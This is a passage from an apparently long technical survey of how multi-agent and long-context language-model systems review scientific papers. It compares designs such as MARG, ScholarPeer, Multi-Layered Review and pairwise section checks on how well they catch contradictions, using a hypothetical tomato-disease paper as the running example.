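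They could separate the effects of the other changes in much the same way. Running the five stages without tools would show what the tools contribute. Running each stage with only the paper, and none of the earlier findings, would show whether the sequence matters. In this second test, the stages would be independent agents that could all run at once, so the result would be useful to anyone building a faster system.

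### MAMORX

Long context windows made this kind of design practical before AAAI-26. *MAMORX* (Taechoyotin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps MARG's division into experiments, clarity and impact but gives every agent the full text. The system runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has a leader and one agent for each of the three concerns. For the 22,000-token tomato paper, these four agents and a few extra components would do the work of the 24 agents that draft comments in MARG. In the abstract, the team credits large context windows with significantly reducing the number of agents and the processing time.

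The extra components cover material that MARG couldn't access. One extracts the figures and checks whether they are clear and fit the title and abstract. Another searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for related work that the paper doesn't cite, and judges the paper's novelty by comparing it with each result. The system also builds a graph of the works that the paper cites.

To evaluate MAMORX, Taechoyotin and colleagues asked 13 graduate students to compare reviews of 30 papers, which produced 140 judgements. From these they calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They estimate that MAMORX would beat a human review 93% of the time and lose to the next-best system, also a multi-agent one, only 12% of the time. These margins are large, but the sample was small and used only one human review per paper, chosen at random. MAMORX also had figures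 and a literature search, so its win rate doesn't show how much dividing concerns among its full-text agents contributed.

The United Nations University's *Announcing the Open-Source Release of the Agentic Paper Review System* describes a simpler version of the same idea. A "specialist" agent reads each paper in full once per criterion and records a score with supporting quotations. An "editor" agent then turns the findings into one review.

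### ScholarPeer and Agent Reviewers

An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time and measures the result, ought to show whether a specialist is worth having. In *SCHOLARPEER*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation on a system they built at Google. ScholarPeer's specialists deal mostly with the surrounding literature. One agent searches for it, another turns the results into a short history of the field, and a third looks for competing methods that the paper under review should have included in its comparisons.

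Pairs of question-and-answer agents then act as sceptics, one pair for novelty and significance and another for technical soundness. The agents that write the questions work from a structured summary of the paper's claims, method and evidence rather than the full paper, because Goyal and colleagues also worry about overload and about details getting lost in the middle of a long text. D'Arcy and colleagues avoided summaries because they can leave out important details. A summary of the tomato paper, for example, could easily omit the sentence about the photographs. The system would then depend on one agent asking how the authors chose their test set and the answering agent finding the sentence in the methods.

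For the ablation, Goyal and colleagues compared ScholarPeer's reviews of 200 papers with those from the reviewer in AI Scientist v2, an automated research system. A language model judged which review was better.

| Part removed | Its job | ScholarPeer's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% |
| Historian | Writes the short history of the field | 81% |
| Literature review | Searches for related work | 79% |
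| Baseline scout | Finds missing comparisons and datasets | 76% |
| Summary | Extracts the claims, method and evidence | 75% |
| Questions and answers | Probes novelty and technical soundness | 59% |

The questions and answers clearly matter most. The four-point drop for the historian amounts to only eight papers, so it may be noise. But none of these tests measures the effect of dividing concerns among agents, because removing an agent also removes its job. Without the baseline scout, no agent is specifically assigned to look for missing comparisons, so the reviews get worse. To learn whether the scout needs to be a separate agent, Goyal and colleagues would have to give its instructions and search tool to another agent and see whether the reviews suffered.

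ScholarPeer's comparison with a single agent comes a little closer. Both sides used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same search tool, and the judge preferred ScholarPeer's review overall for 70.0% of papers and the single agent's for 29.1%. But the two were almost level on technical accuracy (37.2% for ScholarPeer and 36.0% for the single agent). ScholarPeer's lead came from more constructive advice, deeper analysis and a better assessment of significance. ScholarPeer also made about 20 model calls per review, costing around $1.20, so the comparison doesn't control for computation.

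That pattern fits the jobs Goyal and colleagues gave the agents. They also found that AI Scientist v2 was occasionally better than ScholarPeer at noticing internal inconsistencies, such as mathematically impossible probability ratios. They attribute this to ScholarPeer's emphasis on checking claims against outside sources. Dividing a review by concern can evidently make it better at the concerns the designers emphasised and leave it no better, or slightly worse, at others.

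*Agent Reviewers* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work partly by subject. According to its lay summary, agents that specialise in different topics read the paper and discuss it with each other, and one of them can evaluate images and charts. A shared memory of information about earlier papers gives them background in each field. This is more like an editor choosing one referee who knows plant disease and another who knows image recognition than like the AAAI-26 stages. The plant specialist might spot the shared tomato plants, even if its instructions never mentioned test sets, because growers know how much leaves on one plant look alike.

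Lu and colleagues report that their ablations support every module and agent in the system. But as with ScholarPeer, removing a specialist also removes whatever it had to work with. If reviews get worse without the agent that looks at figures, that shows that looking at figures helps, but one agent that could see both the figures and the text might do just as well.

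## What is lost at the boundaries between parts

An agent with the whole paper can check any page against any other. Once a system splits the paper among several agents, an agent may not have a page that changes the meaning of the one it is reading.

Some of the resulting errors are false complaints. Suppose the tomato paper defines λ on page 3 as the weight it gives to blurred photographs. An agent whose chunk starts on page 6 finds λ in an equation and objects that the paper never defines it. Similarly, D'Arcy and colleagues note that an agent that has the introduction but not the experiments may complain that the experiments are missing. Another false complaint started the MARG discussion about MiniImagenet, where a draft comment asked for details that the reviewed paper's appendix already gave.

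Splitting a paper can also cause every agent to miss a fault. If one agent has the tomato paper's accuracy claim and another has the sentence about the shared plants, neither agent sees anything unusual.

An agent that finds an undefined symbol can tell that something is missing and ask about it. The sentence about the photographs seems complete, so an agent has no reason to ask. Most remedies for splitting work much better on gaps that an agent can notice.

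### Task noise, model noise and aggregator noise

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the damage done by cutting a text from the other errors that a split system makes. Their framework covers any task in which agents take notes on chunks and a merging step, which they call the aggregator, turns the notes into an answer. It compares four scores. For an imaginary paper with 20 faults, they might be:

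- **S₀ = 20**, the score of a perfect answer.
- **S₁ = 16**, the score of the best possible merging step, working from perfect notes on every chunk.
- **S₂ = 12**, the score of the real merging step, working from the same perfect notes.
- **S₃ = 6**, the score of the real merging step, working from the notes that the agents really wrote.

The system keeps 6/20 of the ideal score. Xu and colleagues call this ratio its fidelity, and they write it as a product:

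S₃/S₀ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × (S₃/S₂)

0.30 = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50

The equation is true by definition, since S₁ and S₂ cancel. It is useful because each ratio falls below 1 for a different reason. S₁/S₀ falls below 1 when the answer depends on links between chunks that even perfect notes can't preserve (**task noise**). S₂/S₁ falls below 1 when the merging step combines good notes badly (**aggregator noise**). S₃/S₂ falls below 1 when the agents make mistakes in their own chunks (**model noise**), which tends to happen more as the text each agent has to read gets longer.

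Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum:

L(system) = L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model)

1.20 = 0.22 + 0.29 + 0.69

When all three ratios are close to 1, the total loss is about the sum of the three losses. Losses of 2%, 3% and 4% add up to about 9%.

Task noise depends on what the agents may put in their notes as well as on where the cuts fall. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks is to find, say, the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one agent has 3, 8 and 9 and another has 5, 6 and 7. If each reports the second smallest number in its chunk, the merging step receives 8 and 6, and the correct answer, 5, is lost. If each is told to report its two smallest numbers instead, the merging step receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find the answer, so better instructions remove the task noise without moving the cut.

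### When splitting should win

Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting must perform better if the text is long enough. A text of T tokens split into chunks of c tokens has T/c chunks.

1. Every chunk has the same length, so the loss from an agent's mistakes in one chunk stays below some constant k, however long the whole text is. Across all chunks, model noise is at most kT/c.
2. Assume that task noise and aggregator noise together grow no faster than the text. Call their total at most bT.
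3. The split system's loss is then at most (k/c + b)T, which is a fixed amount per token.
4. Assume that the loss of a single model reading everything grows faster than the text, so that its loss per token keeps rising without limit.
5. At some length T₀, the single model's loss per token passes k/c + b. Beyond T₀, the split system does better, even if its agents are weaker models.

If the single model's loss were αT², for example, the crossover would come no later than T₀ = (k/c + b)/α. T₀ is higher for a model that handles long inputs better, because α is smaller, and for a task with more links between chunks, because b is larger.

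The argument doesn't establish how large T₀ is, and a research paper may well be shorter. The second assumption is also optimistic for reviewing. Three chunks form three pairs, but six chunks form 15, and in any pair, one chunk might contain a passage that undermines a claim in the other. If task noise grew with the number of pairs, it would grow faster than the length of the text, and splitting would not be guaranteed to do better at any length.

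### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested the framework by giving several 2024 models six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens, both whole and split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The tasks use different scoring measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Llama, whole text | Llama, best chunk size | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, best chunk size |
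|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Find the Kth largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Summarise a text | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Name the masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

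Splitting helped on five of the six tasks, sometimes by a lot. It also let weak models beat a strong one. On the number task, GPT-4o scored 0.33 when given the whole list, well below GPT-4o mini working on chunks.

The exception is the masked-character task. Identifying the speaker requires clues from conversations throughout the script, and small chunks separate those clues. Llama scored 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks and reached 0.17 only when each chunk was half the script. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect". Their explanation is plausible, but the models did badly on this task even with the whole script, so splitting it could not lower their scores much.

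The "best chunk size" columns make splitting look somewhat better than it is, because they report the best of up to seven sizes, picked after the results were known. On the open questions, only one of Llama's seven sizes beat using the whole text. But choosing a good size in advance may not be very hard. Xu and colleagues tried each size on just five documents and found the same best size for Llama on that task as in a full search. A team building a reviewer could test sizes in much the same way on a few papers containing planted errors.

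They also ran models on undivided texts of increasing length. Llama's score for looking up values was perfect up to 32,000 tokens, then fell to 0.91 at 64,000 and 0.15 at 128,000. On the logarithmic scale, the last doubling multiplied its loss by about 20, which fits the assumption of faster-than-linear growth. GPT-4o made no errors on this task at any length, so the assumption doesn't hold for every model and task within the range they tested.

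For aggregator noise, the team compared plain prompts with prompts from a planner, a model that works out what each agent should report and how to combine the reports. Scores on the number and multiple-choice tasks were visibly higher with the planner's prompts. In all these experiments, Xu and colleagues infer the three kinds of noise from how the scores change with chunk size and prompts, rather than measuring them directly.

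### Which task is most like reviewing?

Some parts of a review need more of the paper than others. Checking the algebra in one equation needs only a small part, so a short chunk should be enough. Judging whether the experiments support the abstract takes more, since the evidence is spread out and no single passage is enough to decide it.

Splitting a review is also harder because the agents don't know in advance what problem they are looking for. In all six tasks, each agent knew the question, or a version of it that the planner had written. For the number task, the planner could specify exactly what to pass on. A planner could do the same for the tomato paper only if it already suspected a problem with the test set. Otherwise, the agent with the methods section would have to pass on every detail that might matter to another section, and its notes would soon be almost as long as the methods.

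An average *Nature*-family paper in Liang and colleagues' data is about a tenth as long as these texts. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 70B still looked up values perfectly. On the number task, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.67 at 1,000 tokens to 0.62 at 16,000, and Llama's from 0.63 to 0.55, although GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Duan and colleagues found losses over a similar range with newer models, so there is some model noise at the length of a paper. It is far smaller than at 128,000 tokens, so splitting would help correspondingly less.

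The framework suggests that splitting an ordinary paper probably does more harm than good when reviewers look for faults that span sections, and may help a little with faults within one section. This is an inference from other tasks, since Xu and colleagues did not test reviewing.

### Dependency and conflict

Task noise covers two problems that *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. **Dependency** means the answer requires combining evidence from several chunks, as with the accuracy claim and the shared plants. **Conflict** means the chunks support different answers, as when the tomato paper's methods mention 4,000 photographs and its results table adds up to 3,600.

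Their system answers questions about long texts. For each chunk, the model fills in a form with the relevant facts, its reasoning, an answer, and a confidence score out of five. The system drops chunks that contain nothing relevant. If the remaining forms are too long for one call, the model first condenses them in groups, keeping the same format. In a last call, the model reads the forms and gives the final answer.

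Each chunk's output includes facts and reasoning to handle dependencies between chunks, because bare answers would give the last call nothing to combine. The confidence scores are for handling conflicts between chunks. To keep the scores consistent, every prompt includes the same worked example about Jerry, an 18-year-old who can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

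Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of removing these features with Llama 3 70B. The full system averaged 41.2 on English-language tasks. The average fell to 39.2 without the calibrated confidence scores, and to 25.9 without the structured form as well. What the agents pass on seems to matter far more here than the confidence scores attached to it. Larger chunks also did better on one set of questions, with diminishing gains between 500 and 6,000 tokens.

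The confidence scores would need care in a reviewer. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the question is where a character is sent to look for a cut-up newspaper. Two chunks point to the garbage, with confidence 3.5 and 4, and one points to a newspaper stand, with confidence 1.5. The system picks the garbage, which is what a question-answering system should do. But a reviewer that settled on 4,000 photographs and moved on would discard a conflict within the paper that it should report. How well systems catch such conflicts is a separate question from how they share notes.

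Conflicts between the agents' own reports are different. If one agent says the paper has no experiments and another describes them, the system should accept the second report. Confidence scores could help if the first agent gives a low score to claims about pages it hasn't seen.

### Thirty conversations in MARG

MARG lets agents ask each other for information they lack instead of filling in a form once. To see how well this worked, one member of D'Arcy's team read the logs of 30 conversations in which agents drafted comments. The conversations came from the experiments, clarity and impact groups on ten papers. The analysis counted only errors apparent from the conversation itself, and each type at most once per conversation.

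| Error | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The leader leaves needed context out of a message | 53% |
| The leader writes the context but puts it before the message marker (included in the row above) | 47% |
| Other agents fail to point out the leader's mistake | 17% |
| An agent ignores relevant information in a message | 10% |
| An agent fails to respond properly | 7% |
| The leader moves on to a later step too early | 7% |
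| The agents get stuck repeating similar messages | 7% |
| The conversation outgrows the context window | 7% |

At least one of these errors occurred in 70% of the conversations. Not all of the errors led to a bad comment, since agents sometimes corrected each other.

MARG delivers only the text after the marker, but the leader often wrote a summary of the paper before the marker and a request to the expert after it. In the example that D'Arcy and colleagues print, the leader had written a real summary, but the expert received the words "here is a summary of the paper: [insert summary here]". The prompt included a warning that this would be a common failure and a second command for sending everything the leader had just written, but the mistake still occurred in nearly half the conversations.

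The leader failed to send the expert its opening summary in 33% of the 30 conversations. In 80% of those, or about eight out of ten, the expert pointed out the problem and the leader corrected it. None of the conversations with this mistake had further errors of missing context, and D'Arcy and colleagues suspect that the early correction served as an example for the rest of the discussion.

A current system could avoid the misplaced marker by putting each message in a separate field, which would have prevented most of the missing context in these logs. This analysis could hardly find the more worrying errors, such as a fluent summary that omits the sentence about the shared plants. An expert that receives "[insert summary here]" can see that something is missing, but neither an expert that receives the fluent summary nor someone who reads only the log can detect the omission. The 80% correction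 rate therefore applies to an unusually obvious omission, and the true rate of missing context may be higher than 53%.

Relying on one coordinator makes such omissions more serious. In MARG, a fact from the methods reaches the expert only if a worker reports it and the leader then repeats it. If the worker and the leader each passed on 80% of the important facts they received, the expert would get 64%. The leader also has to judge which facts are important using only the workers' descriptions.

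### Overlaps, shared pages and questions

The simplest remedy is to let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a passage near a cut appears in both. Xu and colleagues tried an overlap of 1,000 tokens with Llama 70B on four of their tasks, using chunks of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. In eight comparisons, the score rose by 0.01 in two, stayed the same in three and fell in three. The largest change was a drop from 0.63 to 0.54 on the open questions. An overlap could reunite a split description of how the authors took and divided the photographs, but not an abstract and a methods section several pages apart. Scores on the masked-character task, which also involves connecting distant passages, didn't change.

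Giving every agent the abstract and introduction, as PaperMentor does for its section agents, is better suited to connecting a claim with distant evidence. An introduction that outlines the experiments should also stop agents from complaining that there are none, but it rarely defines every symbol or gives every number in the results. In the 22,000-token tomato paper, these two sections would take 2,850 tokens. That was a lot for MARG, whose chunks held 4,096 tokens, but it is little for a current model. Little direct evidence shows how much sharing these sections improves a review.

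An agent can get information from any part of the paper by asking other agents, but only if it identifies the need to ask. In the logs where the conversation exceeded the context window, however, the expert had asked too many questions, sometimes by requesting slightly more detail after every answer.

### Summarising the appendix

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes Multi-Layered Review, a system that separates a paper's main text, up to ten pages, from its appendix and passes a summary across the split. The team, mostly at Sakana AI, chose this design because they found during development that the models' comprehension declined as inputs grew longer, even when the whole input fit in the context window.

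A small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, summarises the appendix, concentrating on the details of the experiments and their implementation. A larger one, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the main text in three passes:

1. It writes an outline of the paper's main ideas.
2. It reads in more detail, adds evidence to its notes, and looks for weaknesses and unstated assumptions.
3. It combines points from those notes with the appendix summary, and with a literature report if the user wants one, and writes the review.

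The summary is meant to prevent false complaints. If the second pass objects that the authors never say how they chose their settings, and the summary lists the settings, the model can drop the objection in the third pass. The design keeps the main text in one piece, so the abstract, methods and results of a typical conference paper stay together. A journal article with a 25-page main text would fit less well.

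The weakness is that the summary is so short. In Teo and colleagues' cost figures, the appendix model reads 66,521 tokens and writes 1,011. It selects what to keep before anyone has raised an objection, so it may leave out the one setting that the reviewer later needs. Drafting the objections first and then searching the appendix for answers might work better.

Such a summary is also little help in finding faults in the appendix. Teo and colleagues ask for experimental details, so the summary could easily omit a wrong step in a proof or a number that disagrees with the main text. The model that writes the review never sees the original pages. If the tomato paper had put the sentence about the shared plants in an appendix, the review could have used it only if Claude Haiku 3.5 had included it in the summary.

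Teo and colleagues' main tests don't measure how much the summary helps, because they ran only the model that reads the main text in both error-detection tests. They used the full system in a study with researchers who uploaded their own manuscripts. The participants agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated (68%) and with 92% of the strengths. Some of the disputed weaknesses may have been questions that the appendix answered, but Teo and colleagues didn't test a version without the summary, and authors have other reasons to disagree with criticism of their work.

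## How contradictions between distant sections are caught or missed

Suppose the 22,000-token tomato paper gives its sample size as 4,000 photographs in the methods section and 3,600 in the results table. To catch the contradiction, a reviewer needs to see both numbers at once, or have a note of one while reading the other.

If a program cuts a paper into six equal parts and two contradictory passages fall at random places, the same agent gets both about one time in six. The real odds are probably better because related passages tend to be near each other, but a methods section and a results table are often pages apart.

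### Pairs and triples of parts

One remedy is to have an agent read each pair of parts together. Six parts form 15 pairs, and eight sections form 28. Each of the six parts appears in five pairs, so the agents read the whole paper five times, or 110,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, that costs about $1.10, compared with 22 cents for one reading. With eight sections, they read the paper seven times, for about $1.54. The cost is tolerable for one paper, but it grows with the number of parts.

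Some conflicts escape even when agents compare every pair:

- The methods section reports 2,500 photographs of healthy plants.
- The appendix reports 1,500 photographs of diseased plants.
- The results section reports 3,600 photographs in total.

Any two of these statements can be true together, so only an agent with all three can see that the total should be 4,000. Checking every set of three sections would take 20 comparisons for a paper split into six sections and 56 for one split into eight.

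A third section can also resolve an apparent conflict. If the authors state in the appendix that they discarded 400 blurred photographs, then a count of 4,000 in the methods and 3,600 in the results are both correct. An agent that compares only the methods with the results would wrongly report a contradiction.

### Asking every part

In MARG, the two numbers can meet through the leader:

1. The leader asks all the workers how many photographs the authors used.
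2. The worker with the methods section replies that there were 4,000.
3. The worker with the results table adds up the rows and replies that there were 3,600.
4. The leader notices the difference and asks whether the authors discarded any photographs.

Because each question goes to every worker, one broadcast can also collect all three facts about the healthy plants, the diseased plants and the total, which a pairwise check can't do.

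The leader may not ask the workers about the right numbers. A paper may contain dozens that ought to agree, and the leader can't spot a suspicious one because it has none of the paper's text. Even if it asks for a total, the worker with the table might correctly reply that its chunk doesn't give one.

The leader may also miss a contradiction when the two numbers arrive several rounds apart. If "4,000" arrives in the first round and "3,600" in the sixth, the leader may by then have only its paraphrase of the earlier answer. If it wrote "several thousand photographs", it can no longer detect the conflict. The worker with the table can object to the conflicting number only if the leader includes it in a message.

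### Comparing sections two at a time

*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that looks for contradictions within a paper by comparing its sections directly, though most of the program deals with references. It catches mistakes in scientific manuscripts while they are being written, as programmers' "linters" do for code. It runs on the researcher's own computer with Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

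In one check, the model reads pairs of sections and looks for numbers, claims or framing that don't match. In another, it looks for contributions that are promised in one section but missing from the rest of the paper. For the tomato paper, the model would see the methods and results together, so it wouldn't depend on a leader to choose which question to ask or on a summary that might omit the number.

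But the model still has to pick out two numbers from two full sections, and it could report a false contradiction in every pair it checks. If it did so in 5% of pairs, independently, it would make at least one false report on 76% of papers with eight sections, which form 28 pairs.

Preparing the text can also remove useful clues. The program replaces every cross-reference with the same marker before the manuscript goes to the model. A reference to Table 3 then no longer identifies the table, which may make it harder to match a number in the text with its source.

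Samsonau reports that the program found 67 of 68 planted errors (98.5%). Those errors were fake citation commands and broken cross-references, which ordinary code can detect by looking for a missing entry or label, so the figure does not measure how often the language model catches contradictions between sections.

### Carrying a summary forward

With a running summary like OpenAIReview's, a model can see both numbers without a leader agent. If the summary includes "4,000 photographs" after the methods section, the model can detect the conflict when it reaches the results table.

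This takes one pass through the paper instead of 15 or 28 comparisons. It can also catch the conflict among three sections if the summary already includes the numbers of both healthy and diseased plants when the model reaches the total.

The weak point of OpenAIReview's summary is that the model must decide what to keep before it has read the rest of the paper. A sample size in the methods doesn't clearly fit any of the summary's categories, such as definitions, equations and claims, so the model might leave it out and then miss a conflicting number in the results table.

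An early mistake in the summary can do more damage than an omission. If the summary records 3,600 photographs when the methods section says 4,000, a results table that lists 3,600 will appear to confirm the wrong number. Rereading the methods would help because the model would then have the results in its notes. The second pass of Teo and colleagues' Multi-Layered Review (MLR) does something similar.

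### One agent for whole-paper consistency

The remaining approach is to give one agent the whole paper and ask it only to look for contradictions. To check a sample size, the agent could list every count of photographs and where it appears, look for an explanation of any differences, and report those it can't explain. It can connect any number of sections, and it has the appendix that might explain the missing 400 photographs.

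The sciwrite-lint program uses this approach as well as comparing pairs. It runs eleven separate checks on the whole paper, including these:

| What the model compares | A fault in the tomato paper |
|---|---|
| Sample sizes in different sections | 4,000 photographs become 3,600 without explanation |
| Numbers in the text and in tables | The text says 94% and the table says 91% |
| Totals and their components | 2,500 and 1,500 photographs make 3,600 |
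| The abstract and the body | The abstract claims ten diseases and the results cover eight |
| Figures and the text | The text describes a rising line and the figure shows a falling one |

So a whole-paper check handles the example at the start of this section, even in a program that also has a pairwise check. The eleven checks take less compute than eleven full readings because the model processes the shared text once and reuses the stored result for each check.

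Someone still has to think of the right check in advance. There is one for sample sizes, but only a more general comparison would catch a conflict over which variety of tomato the authors grew. The agent can also overlook one of two conflicting numbers even when both are in its context window, which is the original problem with long inputs.

### 1,164 planted contradictions

Teo and colleagues built the Contradiction Benchmark to test how often reviewers notice when a paper contradicts itself. They took 257 papers from five artificial intelligence conferences and produced 1,164 altered versions, each with one planted contradiction.

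At first, they had a model rewrite paragraphs around randomly chosen sentences. Some of the resulting errors overturned a claim in the abstract, while others changed a minor detail of the implementation, and it seemed wrong to count these equally. They therefore added a way to grade the errors:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the paper into a graph of claims, evidence, methods, theorems and experimental details, with a quotation for each.
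2. Links show which points support which others.
3. Each point's distance is the smallest number of links between it and a main claim, and a main claim has distance 0.
4. The program picks one point at random from each distance.
5. GPT-4.1 rewrites the paragraph containing that point so that it contradicts the original.

In the tomato paper, the main claim might be that the app diagnoses disease reliably. The accuracy result supports that claim directly, so its distance is 1. The number of photographs supports the accuracy result, so its distance is 2. Distance therefore measures importance to the argument, not position in the paper, and two passages in neighbouring paragraphs may have very different distances. The benchmark can't show whether a conflict between pages 2 and 9 is harder to catch than one between pages 2 and 3.

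The table gives the percentage of contradictions that each system caught. OpenAI's o3 model judged the reviews.

| System | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, four reviews | 73.4 | 47.2 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| MLR, one review | 60.8 | 32.4 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 12.9 | 28.3 |
| LLM-Review with Claude | 35.4 | 22.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 16.4 |
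| LLM-Review with GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| AgentReview | 14.8 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.0 |

LLM-Review is Liang and colleagues' single-pass system run on a newer model. AI Reviewer combines several reviews into one, and AgentReview simulates a panel of three reviewers. MLR ran without its appendix summary or literature search, so its results come from three passes over the main text.

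The result above 70% is for the most serious contradictions, and it counts an error as caught if any of four reviews found it. A single review caught 60.8% of these contradictions. If a wrong number of photographs is at distance 2, a single review would catch that kind of error about a fifth of the time.

If each of the four reviews had an independent 60.8% chance of catching a distance-0 error, together they would catch about 98%. They caught 73.4%, so they must often have missed the same errors. Rereading still helps, and the catch rate was still rising at six reviews, but it does not replace changing how the model looks for errors.

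None of these systems divides the main text among agents. Teo and colleagues describe MARG but didn't test it; they chose their baselines for available code, variety and cost. The results show that a careful reader of the main text beats several less careful ones, but not how that reader would compare with a leader and workers or with pairwise checks.

### What the model change shows

MLR used Claude Sonnet 4, while the other systems used OpenAI models, so its lead could have come from the model alone. To test this, Teo and colleagues ran LLM-Review with the same Claude model, and its overall detection rate rose from 6.4% to 16.4%. MLR's single review, which used that model but a different procedure, reached 28.3%. They conclude that both the model and the design matter.

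The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The original LLM-Review cut the paper off after 6,500 tokens, while the Claude version had no such limit, so some of the ten-point gain may have come from access to the rest of the paper. The test can't separate that effect from the effect of changing the model.

MLR's advantage doesn't seem to depend heavily on making three separate calls. When Teo and colleagues merged the three prompts into one, the detection rate was 24.8% on a subset of 497 altered papers, compared with 28.3% for the separate passes on the full set. The instructions to understand the paper before criticising it may account for much of the improvement. At distance 4, though, the combined prompt caught only 3.8% of errors, compared with 12.9% for the separate passes. This is only weak evidence that another reading helps most with small details, because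 the two samples differ and there are fewer errors at that distance.

The planted contradictions may also be easier to catch than natural ones. People examined 50 of them and judged that 34% didn't flow from sentence to sentence, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. An agent could sometimes find a contradiction by noticing the awkward paragraph, without connecting it to anything elsewhere. This would help a system that splits the text as much as one that reads it whole, and make both look better at finding distant conflicts than they are.

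The judge's errors, by contrast, may make the rates in the table somewhat too low. In 50 reviews where people had confirmed that MLR found the contradiction, o3 gave credit only 86.8% of the time on average. Like the AAAI-26 team's planted-error test, the benchmark measures recall and doesn't penalise a review for false complaints.

### Mistakes in withdrawn papers

Teo and colleagues also tested the systems on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment explaining the problem. These papers contain real mistakes that at least one person missed before posting.

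MLR raised a similar problem in 26.1% of cases and exactly the same problem in 16.1%. The next-best results were AgentReview's 18.5% for similar problems and AI Reviewer's 9.0% for exactly the same problem. All of these rates are far below MLR's rate for the most serious planted contradictions.

The strict count may be too low. One author withdrew a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9. MLR's review said the paper had not convincingly established Lemmas 7 and 9, and singled out the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9, but the judge didn't accept this as an exact match. On the other hand, a reviewer can doubt a difficult proof without having found the error, so the looser count may be too high.

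Under the looser count, MLR caught a smaller share of errors in longer papers: 32.2% in papers of up to ten pages, 25.3% in papers of 11 to 20 pages, and 14.3% in papers of 21 to 30 pages. MLR's design caps the main text at ten pages, so the drop may not be evidence that models struggle with length. If the cap applied here, the model was never given most of a 25-page paper, and a better memory for distant passages would not have helped.

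Half the withdrawn papers were in mathematics, where the fatal mistake may be a single bad step in a proof. Finding that step is a different task from noticing that two sections disagree, so the low scores on these papers shouldn't be treated as a detection rate for contradictions. They are still a reason not to trust results from planted errors too much.

### What happens when someone finds the right pages first

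*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) comes closer to separating the search for a contradiction from the ability to recognise one. It tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in humans. Each model received a full paper and a form with 77 questions.

One question was about contradictions and gave examples, including inconsistent sample sizes. A clinician-scientist in training had already looked for contradictions in the papers and discussed them with the team, which gave the team 13 to test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller GPT-5 Nano found none.

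The team then isolated the material for each of the 13. They gave the models only the sections of text, figures or tables in which a person had already found the contradiction. The results were very different:

| Model | Found in full papers | Found in isolated material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | No results, because of access limits |

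GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both caught a contradiction that required interpreting a photograph of a laboratory gel. All three models that returned results missed a conflict over which mice the researchers had used.

The team attributes the failures on full papers to limits of the context window. The papers fit in the window, because the team had chosen models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The team may mean that the models used long inputs poorly, which agrees with other evidence on long texts. But the full-paper call also required answers to dozens of other questions, and a model might search for contradictions more thoroughly if that were its only task. Asking only the contradiction question about the full papers would help separate these explanations.

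Isolating the relevant passages shortened the text, but more importantly, a person had already found them and put them together, so the model had little left to search for. Cutting a paper into chunks doesn't find the passages or put them together, and might even separate them.

Pairwise checking is the closest automatic equivalent, because one of the pairs should contain both passages. That pair would also contain the rest of both sections, so 12 out of 13 is probably near the upper limit. A fair test would include many pairs with no known contradiction to measure how often the model invents one. In the full papers, GPT-5 reported two contradictions that it had made up or based on a misreading, and GPT-5 Nano reported four.

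The human evaluator's list was also incomplete. GPT-5 found only 1 of its 13 contradictions in the full papers, but it found five other real ones that the evaluator had missed. Another reader would have listed different contradictions. The models were much worse at recovering this evaluator's list than at finding contradictions of any kind, though with 13 cases the size of the difference is uncertain.

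### Searching a whole paper without a hint

*Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes searching from scanning. A model searches when the question specifies what to find, such as "What accuracy did the app reach on new plants?" If it is asked instead to find problems in the test design, it has to scan the paper and decide what might be relevant. The paper's benchmark, ScholScan, has 1,800 scanning questions based on 715 papers from 13 fields.

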